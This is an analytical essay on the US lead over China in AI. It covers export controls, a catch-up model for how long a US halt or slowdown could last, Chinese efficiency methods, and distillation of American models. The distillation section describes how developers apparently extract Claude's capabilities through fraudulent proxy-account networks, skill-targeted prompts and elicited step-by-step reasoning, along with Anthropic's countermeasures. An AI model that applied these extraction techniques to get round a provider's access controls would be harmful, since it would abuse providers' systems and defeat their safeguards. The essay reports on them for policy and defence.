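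That calculation probably understates the effect of the controls, because it treats Chinese spending as fixed. A company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to budget for them, and if its models are worse as a result, it earns less to spend on the next ones. Many Chinese buyers would probably have bought more without the controls. By ChinaTalk's count, slightly over half of China's compute is smuggled or rented abroad, and its author heard many stories of Chinese customers making "dogged requests" to rent from small cloud companies. Buyers wouldn't go to that trouble if money were their only constraint. But smuggling and renting abroad also limit how much the controls can have achieved.

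The US compute lead depends on both better American chip designs and export controls, so it can't be cleanly divided between them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and says Huawei's newest chip still trails the H100 of 2022. But without export controls, Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips, and the better designs would help both countries' developers. The controls, in turn, would achieve little if Chinese developers could get equally good chips elsewhere.

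The equipment controls help keep Chinese chips behind American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes Huawei's difficulties to these controls, which stop its manufacturer, SMIC, from getting the machines it needs to move beyond an older production process. Feith credits American and allied controls "in significant part" for Chinese chips falling further behind. China would have struggled to catch up in chipmaking anyway, so some of this gap would exist without the controls.

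Another way to estimate the effect is to project what would happen if the US changed the rules now. In the Institute for Progress projections that Astral Codex Ten used, the US adds between 1.7 and about 30 times as much compute as China in 2026, depending on smuggling and chip sales. The ratio of total compute would change more slowly. Suppose the US starts with ten times China's compute and doubles its own in a year. The overall ratio stays at 10 if the US adds ten times as much as China, and falls to about 3 if it adds only 1.7 times as much.

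The 1.7 figure is somewhat doubtful as a forecast. To add that much compute, Chinese companies would have to buy well over half as much as American ones, but in 2025 they were spending a quarter as much. Cheaper and better chips would raise their spending, and the state could pay for more, but they might run out of capital before they ran out of chips to buy. Still, the chips available to them would be a large improvement. The Institute for Progress calculated that Nvidia's H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and said that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

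Rhodium also estimates that ending smuggling and unregulated rental, and withdrawing the licences Washington has granted for H200 sales, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. By that estimate, the US has missed out on about half of its possible lead because of how it has run the controls.

A fair guess is that the ratio would now be 3 or 4 if the controls had never existed, compared with about 6 today. A sixfold lead is about 2.6 doublings of compute, of which the controls would account for 0.6 to 1. Most of the existing lead therefore comes from American spending. The controls matter more for the US lead in a year or two, because Chinese buyers would gain much more from access to Nvidia's best chips now than they would have in 2022.

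## How long could the US slow down or halt before China caught up?

The best Chinese models are about six months behind, but Chinese developers would probably need longer than that to catch up if American companies halted development. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would take "approximately a year" to catch up with a halted US. They reasoned that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. A halt would stop the supply of new models and methods.

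In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), two contributors to the forum LessWrong, similarly divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the US. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has expressed this distinction as an equation.

### The catch-up equation

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower. The follower does its own research, which moves it forward at speed a. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap G every month. Its total speed is therefore

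a + δG

Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead, because the follower has a lot to learn, and it slows to zero as the follower catches up.

Suppose the leader halts. The gap now shrinks at the follower's speed, a + δG, and that speed itself falls as the gap gets smaller. After t months the remaining gap is (G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ, where G is the gap at the moment of the halt. Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

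T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a

At the moment of the halt, the ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If u = 4, the follower is getting four times as much from diffusion as from its own research.

For example, suppose American developers at full speed make one unit of progress a month and Chinese developers are six months behind, so that G = 6. If the lag has been steady, Chinese developers must also be making one unit of progress a month. The values a = 0.204 and δ = 0.133 fit these conditions, with about a fifth of Chinese progress coming from domestic research and the rest from diffusion. Then u is about 3.9 and the catch-up time is about 12 months.

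| Months since the US halted | Remaining gap, in months of full-speed US progress | Chinese speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The Chinese developers close more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months but need another six to close the rest, because by then they have little left to copy and must rely on their own slow research. If they had not needed American help, they would have kept moving at a speed of 1 and caught up in six months. The catch-up time therefore equals the capability lag for a follower that does all its own research, and is longer the more the follower depends on the leader. It is twice the lag at u = 3.9 and three times the lag at u = 15.8.

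### What chips and copying each change

Export controls mainly affect *a*, the follower's own research. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times the chips to do research twice as fast.

If China had four times as much compute when the halt began, a would double to 0.408 and the catch-up time in the example would fall from 12 months to about 8. If American companies instead managed to halve δ, perhaps by preventing distillation, the catch-up time would rise to about 16 months. Cutting China's compute to a quarter would also give about 16, but halving δ well before the halt would make China fall further behind while both countries were still running at full speed. The lag would grow from six months towards 12, covering most of that distance in two years, and the catch-up time would rise towards 24.

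This is one way to get the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks is possible. A lead of that size might permit a two-year halt, whereas today's lead permits a year at most.

Gan also ran a fuller simulation in which both countries' compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The baseline catch-up time is again 12 months. It rises to 13.5 months if the follower's own research is 25% slower, which under square-root returns requires taking away 44% of its compute. It rises to 13.3 months if the follower's research capacity grows half as fast, and to 14.9 months if diffusion halves. The follower's growing stock of chips speeds up its research during the halt, which limits all of these gains.

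According to the paper, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. It needs less than six months because compute has grown since the leader covered the same ground.

That comparison does not measure the effect of selling chips to China. The follower that takes 4.4 months gets no help from diffusion, so the two cases differ in more than compute. And the follower that takes 12 months is extremely weak, doing only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce.

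### Does a year fit the compute figures?

The model can't confirm the 12-month figure because Gan took that figure from Lifland and colleagues, who offered it as a judgment and published no calculation. Gan then worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make a 12-month catch-up time consistent with their estimate of the lag. With constant speeds, diffusion would have to supply 94% of Chinese progress if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. In the fuller simulation, the share is 81% for a six-month lag. Gan says that these shares come from the model and that nobody has measured them.

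The 12-month figure fits poorly with independent figures on compute. In Gan's simulation, the leader has almost 60 times as much compute as the follower (who has 1.7% of the leader's), but the US has only about six times as much as China. Under square-root returns, a sixfold lead means that Chinese research runs at about 41% of the American speed when both sides have equally good models, compared with 13% in the simulation.

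The paper includes a case close to the real ratio, in which the follower catches up in 7.6 months. That follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, and it gets 41% of its progress from diffusion. Even if a follower with a sixth of the leader's compute learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in a little over nine months by the paper's formula. For catching up to take 12 months without diffusion, the US would need nearly 12 times China's compute.

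So either a year is too long an estimate or Chinese developers get much less research out of their chips than the square-root rule implies. The second is possible, because they may have to spend a larger share of their compute on customers, and they work with a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei hardware spread over many companies. But individual companies are more evenly matched than the two countries. Parrack estimates that a compute lead of 3.5 to 1 lets an American company do research about 1.9 times as fast, which matches the square-root rule. On those numbers, the catch-up time would be about seven months.

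The answer therefore depends heavily on how much additional compute speeds up research, and the evidence on this is weak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, which suggests that chips matter a lot. But doubling the number of experiments does not double the rate of discovery, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

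How soon China could catch up depends partly on whether researchers can make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of this, with opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, researchers and compute substitute for each other easily, which would mean that China could overcome a chip shortage with talent or with AI systems that do research. The second model, which accounts for experiments having to get bigger as frontier models do, shows almost no substitution, so extra talent would achieve little without extra chips. The data on both compute and wages were limited, and the paper does not choose between the models.

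Chips could also matter more as AI systems take over research. If this raised the exponent from 0.5 (the square root) to 0.75, a company with 3.5 times the compute would work 2.6 times as fast instead of 1.9 times, and a country with six times the compute would work nearly four times as fast. In Gan's closest case to that last figure, catching up takes 9.1 months.

With a six-month lead, a complete halt could last between seven and 12 months before Chinese developers caught up, and the compute figures make seven to nine months more likely. If the lead is three months, these numbers roughly halve. All of these estimates assume that Chinese developers learn from American models gradually. Neither the equation nor the simulation accounts for the theft of a finished model's parameters, which could close the gap in a day.

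The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time the chip controls add. Without them, the US would probably have 3 or 4 times as much compute as China instead of 6 times, so China would have 1.5 to 2 times as much as it has now. In the worked example, the extra compute would speed up Chinese research and bring Chinese models closer to American ones before any halt began. China would then catch up in about 9.5 to 10.5 months instead of 12.

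If China started with the faster research speed that a sixfold US compute lead implies, it would catch up in five and a half to seven months instead of about nine. The controls would then add roughly one and a half to three and a half months of possible halt. This is a minority of the total, but the difference between nine months and a year of safety work still matters.

### Slowing down without halting

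The model is more encouraging about pacing. Let the leader keep moving at a reduced speed v. The gap now grows by v each month and shrinks by a + δG, so it settles where the two are equal, at

(v − a)/δ

If v is at least as large as a, this is zero or more and the follower never overtakes the leader. Otherwise, the follower eventually does. Gan calls this the overtaking threshold, and it depends only on the follower's own research. Diffusion can bring a follower very close to the leader but not past it, because the follower would have nothing left to copy.

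The table applies this to two versions of the worked example, both starting with a six-month lag. The first uses a = 0.20, which fits the 12-month judgment. The second uses a = 0.41 and δ = 0.099, which fit a sixfold compute lead under square-root returns. Like the original example, both versions are illustrative and assume constant speeds.

| US speed | Chinese research at 0.20 of full US speed | Chinese research at 0.41 of full US speed |
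|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | Level after 12 months | Level after 9 months |
| One tenth | Level after 16 months | Level after 11 months |
| One quarter | Never level, but the gap shrinks towards 0.3 months of US progress | Level after 16 months |
| One half | Never level, but the gap shrinks towards 2.2 months | Never level, but the gap shrinks towards 0.9 months |

If the US slowed to half speed, it would stay ahead in both versions no matter how long the slowdown lasted. Two years at half speed would delay American models by 12 months, the same delay as a 12-month halt, but the US would still be ahead at the end by 2.4 months of full-speed progress in the first version and 1.4 months in the second.

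After those two years, the US would have much less room for error. If it then had to halt completely, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months in the first version and three in the second. Some of this loss would not show up in the usual measure of the lead. A gap equal to 2.2 months of full-speed progress would take the US 4.5 months to build at half speed, so observers would report that China was 4.5 months behind and might conclude that little had changed.

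A halt followed by a return to full speed would restore more of the lead. In the first version, the two sides would be level after 12 months, and a year later the US would be almost five months ahead again. But any surprise while they were level, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a failed American training run, would leave the US behind. Steady pacing reduces this risk by keeping some of the lead throughout.

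In Gan's simulation, the reserve shrinks under several policies. A leader that devotes 5% of its compute to making models more capable, instead of the usual 50%, keeps its lead until the end of the simulation, but its catch-up time drops as low as 4.5 months. If the leader must do its research with older models, the catch-up time drops as low as 3.9 months. The leader needs a research share of at least about 0.85% to keep its lead. A leader that cuts that share to 0.5% and devotes a quarter of its compute to safety loses the lead after about 20 months.

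That 0.85% floor looks far too low for the real world, because it depends on the follower being very weak, as the 12-month figure requires. The floor is roughly the point where the leader puts as much effective compute into research as the follower does. With a sixfold compute lead, it would be half of one sixth, or about 8%.

Proposals fall on both sides of 8%. Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves 5% for capabilities. They expect the safety research to improve capabilities as much as another 5% would, for an effective total of 10%, just above the 8% floor. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capabilities at 15% of compute from January 2027, which leaves more room above the floor. In their example of a company's disclosure, 64% of compute currently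 goes to capabilities. Cutting that to 15% would reduce research speed by about half, as in the bottom row of the table. They estimate the cap would delay the period of very rapid AI progress by a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent a disaster unless governments use the time to agree on something more durable.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a leading US company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, it can match the Chinese company's research speed with 29% of its own research compute and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that if the US company used 57%, twice as much compute as the Chinese company, it could slow down and still extend its lead.

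The first part of this argument agrees with the overtaking threshold, since a US company that matches its Chinese rival's own research won't fall behind. But the Chinese company also advances through diffusion, so the US company has to match both to keep its lead steady. Using Parrack's figures and a six-month lag, a US company that spent twice as much as its rival would see its lead shrink to just under three months of progress. Diffusion would have to fall sharply for the lead to grow on that budget. Parrack proposes using some of the time to protect American companies from theft and distillation, and the argument depends on that protection working.

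The figure of 1.9 is for companies with equally good models. A leader's better models should make its chips more productive, which helps the US. But China could gain by pooling its chips. If that cut OpenAI's lead in compute to 1.4 to 1, OpenAI's research would be only about 20% faster than the Chinese project's, and matching China would take roughly 70% of OpenAI's research compute. The US could still pace, but it would have to pool chips too or accept a smaller slowdown.

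### What if AI speeds up its own development?

A common objection to any slowdown is that recursive self-improvement makes a lost lead permanent. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose says that a country that fell behind on missiles in the Cold War could build more and close the gap. With an AI that keeps improving itself, he says, it may be "impossible for you to ever catch up".

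The first step of this reasoning is sound. Gan's simulation runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If a developer stays six months behind the leader, the gap in ability therefore grows from 6% of the total progress at the start to about 70% when the leader finishes.

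It is less clear whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI would have to take over research tasks quickly enough and also get steadily more work out of each chip. The first condition looks likely to hold. The second could go either way, because it requires a return above 1 and the estimate is 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations leave out the compute needed for training and experiments, so a shortage of chips could prevent an acceleration that the model allows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute is the main bottleneck, in which case better software alone cannot cause an explosion.

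In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are slightly more sceptical that acceleration already sustains itself. They calculate that it does so if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, but report that it has been rising.

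Even with some acceleration, a country that has fallen behind can recover if it has enough compute. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader still finishes first, about three and a half months after restarting, because it has far more compute and the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead. This result contradicts Brose's claim, but it again depends on the follower being very weak. By the same formulas, a follower with a sixth of the leader's compute would finish after about 31 months, before the leader restarted. In that case, the US could halt for about two years and still finish first, provided that China did nothing decisive with its temporary lead.

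If acceleration is self-sustaining, the US should not count on regaining its lead. A Chinese developer that passed a halted American one could be far ahead within months, and extra chips might not close the gap in time. The seven to 12 months would therefore be a hard limit on a halt, and the US would have to restart well before they ran out, because it would need time to notice how close China was and to get its own research moving again.

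## How far do Chinese efficiency gains make up for fewer chips?

Chinese developers have about a sixth as much compute as American developers, and better methods can partly make up for the shortage. If a new training method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a developer with one sixth of the leader's compute can train a model that used to require one third of it. But the method narrows the gap only if the leader doesn't use it too.

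Suppose Chinese developers have 100 units of compute and American developers have 600. The table shows how much compute the old method would need to match each side's results.

| Who uses the new method | Chinese compute is worth | US compute is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 600 | 6 |
| Chinese developers only | 200 | 600 | 3 |
| Both | 200 | 1,200 | 6 |

In the last row the ratio is back at 6, but Chinese developers can now train a model they could not train before. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model, and this puts the developers with the biggest budgets further ahead in absolute terms. Both ideas come from *Social and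 Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data instead of compute.

The access effect can be very large. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread similarly. The largest developers would probably discover such a capability first and have some time to prepare defences before others could reproduce it. A constant compute ratio therefore keeps the US ahead, but China can still reach any particular capability before long.

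They also give two reasons why the gap might change. On a task with a maximum score, such as reading handwritten digits, the leader runs out of room to improve and everyone else catches up. And a developer that keeps its methods secret is the only one to benefit from them, as in the middle row of the table. At present secrecy mostly favours the Americans, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed technical reports and the leading American companies publish much less.

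### What DeepSeek and Moonshot have saved

Several of the largest recent savings are in running models for users. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores numbers about each token it has read so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory when the text is long, and comparing each new token with everything in it takes a lot of compute.

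DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways to shrink the cache. Some layers merge the entries for a few neighbouring tokens into one, then compare each new token only with the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and compare each new token with all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token and 10% as much cache memory as the earlier V3.2. The savings are smaller on short texts.

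DeepSeek went further with a smaller model released in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that several layers now share one cache, stored in a less precise number format, which cuts the cache to about a quarter of its size in the previous Flash model. The new model also skips much of its upper layers' work while reading, so it uses 8 billion parameters per token to read and 16 billion to write. That suits AI agents, which read far more than they write.

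A company that serves its models more efficiently can use the freed chips for research. If it uses 60% of its chips to serve users and 40% for research, halving the compute needed for serving frees 30% of its chips, which raises the share available for research to 70%. But this works only if demand stays the same, and cheaper or better models attract more users. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it was short of compute, according to genaiassembling's newsletter post *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek restricted access to its models after releasing R1 in 2025, presumably for the same reason, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

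To save compute in training, both companies use a design called mixture of experts. It divides much of the model into many small networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model can then hold more knowledge without doing more calculation. According to Kimi K3's technical report, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, but uses only 104 billion parameters and 16 experts at a time. In its announcement of K3, Moonshot credits this design, new ways of passing information through the model, and better data with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that this figure measures how much the model improves in training for a given amount of compute.

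DeepSeek's figures allow a separate estimate. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash was about as good as V4-Pro at reasoning, coding and general knowledge, with about a quarter as many active parameters (those used for each token). However, it was trained on more text, 45 trillion tokens against 33 trillion. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for V4.1-Flash, a saving of a little over half. This leaves out experiments and later training. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better data, and acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific work that needs expert knowledge.

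### Would American developers gain more from the same methods?

The table at the start assumed that a new method helps everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The harder target took more compute with either design, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

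When they extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale). Because both changes worked better at large scale, they conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new methods than those with small budgets.

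The difference between the US and China would be smaller. The two LSTM results imply that the transformer's advantage grows with roughly the cube root of compute. A developer with six times the compute would then gain about 1.8 times as much from a method of this kind, so its sixfold lead would be equivalent to about an elevenfold lead with the old method. Most methods don't scale this way. The smaller improvements the researchers tested, such as better ways to encode word positions, helped about equally at every model size they tried. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so applying the results to models like Kimi K3 is a long extrapolation.

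Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort efficiency methods into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly with a lot of compute. In their experiments, the first group made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient, so they expect progress to continue even where chips are scarce. Their second group includes mixture of experts and sparse attention, in which a model compares each token with only some of the others. DeepSeek uses both, which suggests that American companies with more chips would benefit at least as much from adopting them. However, Gundlach and colleagues classify mixture of experts differently, treating it as a twofold gain at every scale.

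The pattern might also reflect which methods researchers have looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods suited to large scale because their compute was growing fast. Developers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find different methods that work well without more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves open whether efficiency gains grow with the compute budget, because answering that would take direct comparisons at very different budgets.

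Evidence from released models suggests that chips matter more than efficiency gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, methods shared across developers and methods specific to one developer. For the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Shared methods made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold.

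They estimate that ten times the training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a sixth of the compute would lower them by about 0.61. If the leader scores 80% on the test, a developer with equally good methods and a sixth of the training compute would score about 68%.

Efficiency mattered much more for smaller models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low score on the test fell by a factor of 50. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came close to larger models on everyday tasks but not on the hardest ones. However, DeepSeek did not stand out for efficiency in the data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft, which specialised in small models. The data cover one main benchmark and end before the models of 2026, so DeepSeek's current efficiency remains uncertain.

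### Did the controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

The controls may have been partly self-defeating. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the shortage of hardware forced Chinese developers to find efficient methods they might otherwise have neglected. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, which found that Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little computation after the controls of October 2022. They present this as an association, and Chinese companies had a reason to economise even without the controls, because they had less money than American ones. Most of these topics concern running and adapting models, so the shift is weak evidence about training new frontier models.

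The opposing view is that efficiency improves everywhere at about the same pace. Amodei argued this in January 2025, after DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to American ones at a much lower reported training cost. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports that he said the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models of a year earlier, by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in compute, and concluded that it could have cost an eighth as much to train as those models without beating the trend. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* covers his argument that American companies could copy the savings and combine them with more chips.

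The result depends on which American model one compares with V3. Sanderson and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, while V3 took 2.8 million on inferior chips. Llama used 11 times as many chip-hours, but the models were released five months apart, and Amodei's trend would predict a factor of less than two over that period. Llama did not use mixture of experts, a design that the same researchers estimate can speed up training about sevenfold. Much of V3's advantage over Llama therefore came from a design that Google researchers had helped develop years earlier and that any American company could use.

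Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain took about 12 months. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) puts the general trend at a doubling of efficiency every eight to nine months, or 2.5 to 2.8 times a year. K3's gain is at the bottom of that range and well below Amodei's fourfold figure. DeepSeek's saving of more than half within a few months was faster, but it came from a smaller model, where large savings are more common. The controls may still have made Chinese developers more efficient than they would otherwise have been, but there is little sign here that they have pulled ahead of everyone else.

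One kind of saving, making do with slower links between chips, does shrink the American lead. The 2022 rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, and DeepSeek has worked hard on that problem. *DeepSeek-V4* describes splitting the work into small waves, so that chips calculate one part while sending and receiving others. This made the model run 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in general use, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and it allows slower links without a loss of speed. American companies can use the same technique, but they gain less from tolerating slow links because they can buy fast ones.

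A chip shortage may also slow the search for new methods, which takes experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that even if China can train a competitive model, it can try fewer approaches than the US. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently did not think efficiency had solved the problem, since he said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

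### How much of the compute gap have they closed?

Scharre forecast in 2024 that developers cut off from better chips would trail the frontier by two to three years. Chinese models are only about six months behind. He assumed the controls would work as well as possible, and they have not, which explains part of the difference.

His growth rates can be used to check whether Chinese developers are unusually efficient. He estimated that the compute used for the largest models doubled every seven months, on top of efficiency doubling every eight to nine. If both countries progress at those rates with equally good methods, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute will be about ten months behind. One with 1/3.5 of the compute, Parrack's estimate for a leading Chinese company, will be about seven months behind.

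A six-month lag would be expected if the leader had three times as much compute. Chinese developers therefore do better than expected from their chips alone, by a factor of about 1.2 if companies are the right comparison and about 2 if countries are. Some of that must come from distillation and other copying, so the advantage from their own better methods is probably smaller. The growth rates behind this estimate are old, but if progress has sped up since 2024, as Epoch AI finds, a six-month lag represents a larger gap in compute, and the Chinese efficiency advantage is even smaller.

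This holds only while American developers keep using new methods. If they paused, they would stop benefiting from the performance effect, while Chinese developers would still benefit from the access effect. At Scharre's rates, a developer with a sixth of the compute could match a halted leader in about 22 months through efficiency alone, or in about ten months if its compute also kept doubling every seven months. Both figures assume that Chinese developers could maintain the worldwide pace of discovery without any new American research, which is doubtful.

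## How much Chinese progress is copied from US models, and would it slow if they did?

The more Chinese developers depend on copying American work, the longer they would need to catch up if the US halted. Anyone planning a slowdown therefore needs to know how large the gap would be if the US slowed, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, and today's lag doesn't show that.

American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of relying on copying their models are implying that the US could safely slow down for longer than it could if Chinese progress came mainly from Chinese engineers' own work.

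tilmanr and Schaeffer count domestic compute, talent and data as home-grown. Their list of what comes from the US includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, staff who return from American companies, practice tasks bought for training, and American models used as research assistants. Published American research belongs on the list too. Most Chinese models mix the two: Moonshot's engineers designed Kimi K3 themselves, but they used a mixture-of-experts design that Google researchers had helped to develop, and Anthropic accuses the company of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale. No one can split such a model neatly into Chinese and American parts.

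Of these routes, tilmanr and Schaeffer pay the most attention to distillation, because it may matter a great deal and American companies can do something about it.

### How to copy a model through its paid interface

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In its original form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. A competitor usually sees only the text the teacher produces, so it trains the student to write similar text.

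Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese developers instead use proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

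The developer then sends large numbers of prompts aimed at a particular skill and trains its own model on the best answers. It can also use the teacher model in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Anthropic says that some developers had Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for this purpose, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers.

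Imitation works well for skills that show up in the text, such as the steps of a solution or when to use a tool. It works less well for long tasks, because a model trained mostly on successful attempts gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This could explain why Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests of short, well-defined tasks, although other explanations also fit those results.

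Copying is also harder because American companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the full reasoning is valuable training material. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still teach a student model to work through a problem.

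Anthropic's defences include software to detect suspicious patterns across accounts, stricter identity checks, and sharing information with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, as saying that by July 2026 the company was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week". Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that this kind of distillation is illegal.

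Copying is hard to detect because each request can look normal. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts to have 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have.

Some newer methods may be even harder to stop. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises accusations from September that Chinese developers silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude and bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Requests from real customers lack the repetitive pattern that reveals a distillation campaign, and a developer that buys transcripts doesn't need to contact Claude.

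### The evidence for large-scale copying

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading | February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | June |
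| Alibaba | 151 million in one operation | chain-of-thought reasoning | September |

Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the February cases with high confidence, using IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked the timing against the company's published product plans.

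Other American sources make similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which unlike Anthropic have no product to protect, warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

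The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, collected the accusations in October in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, and warns that nobody has independently verified the figures. It uses Anthropic's June number for Alibaba. With the September number, the total for the same four companies would be at least 167 million exchanges.

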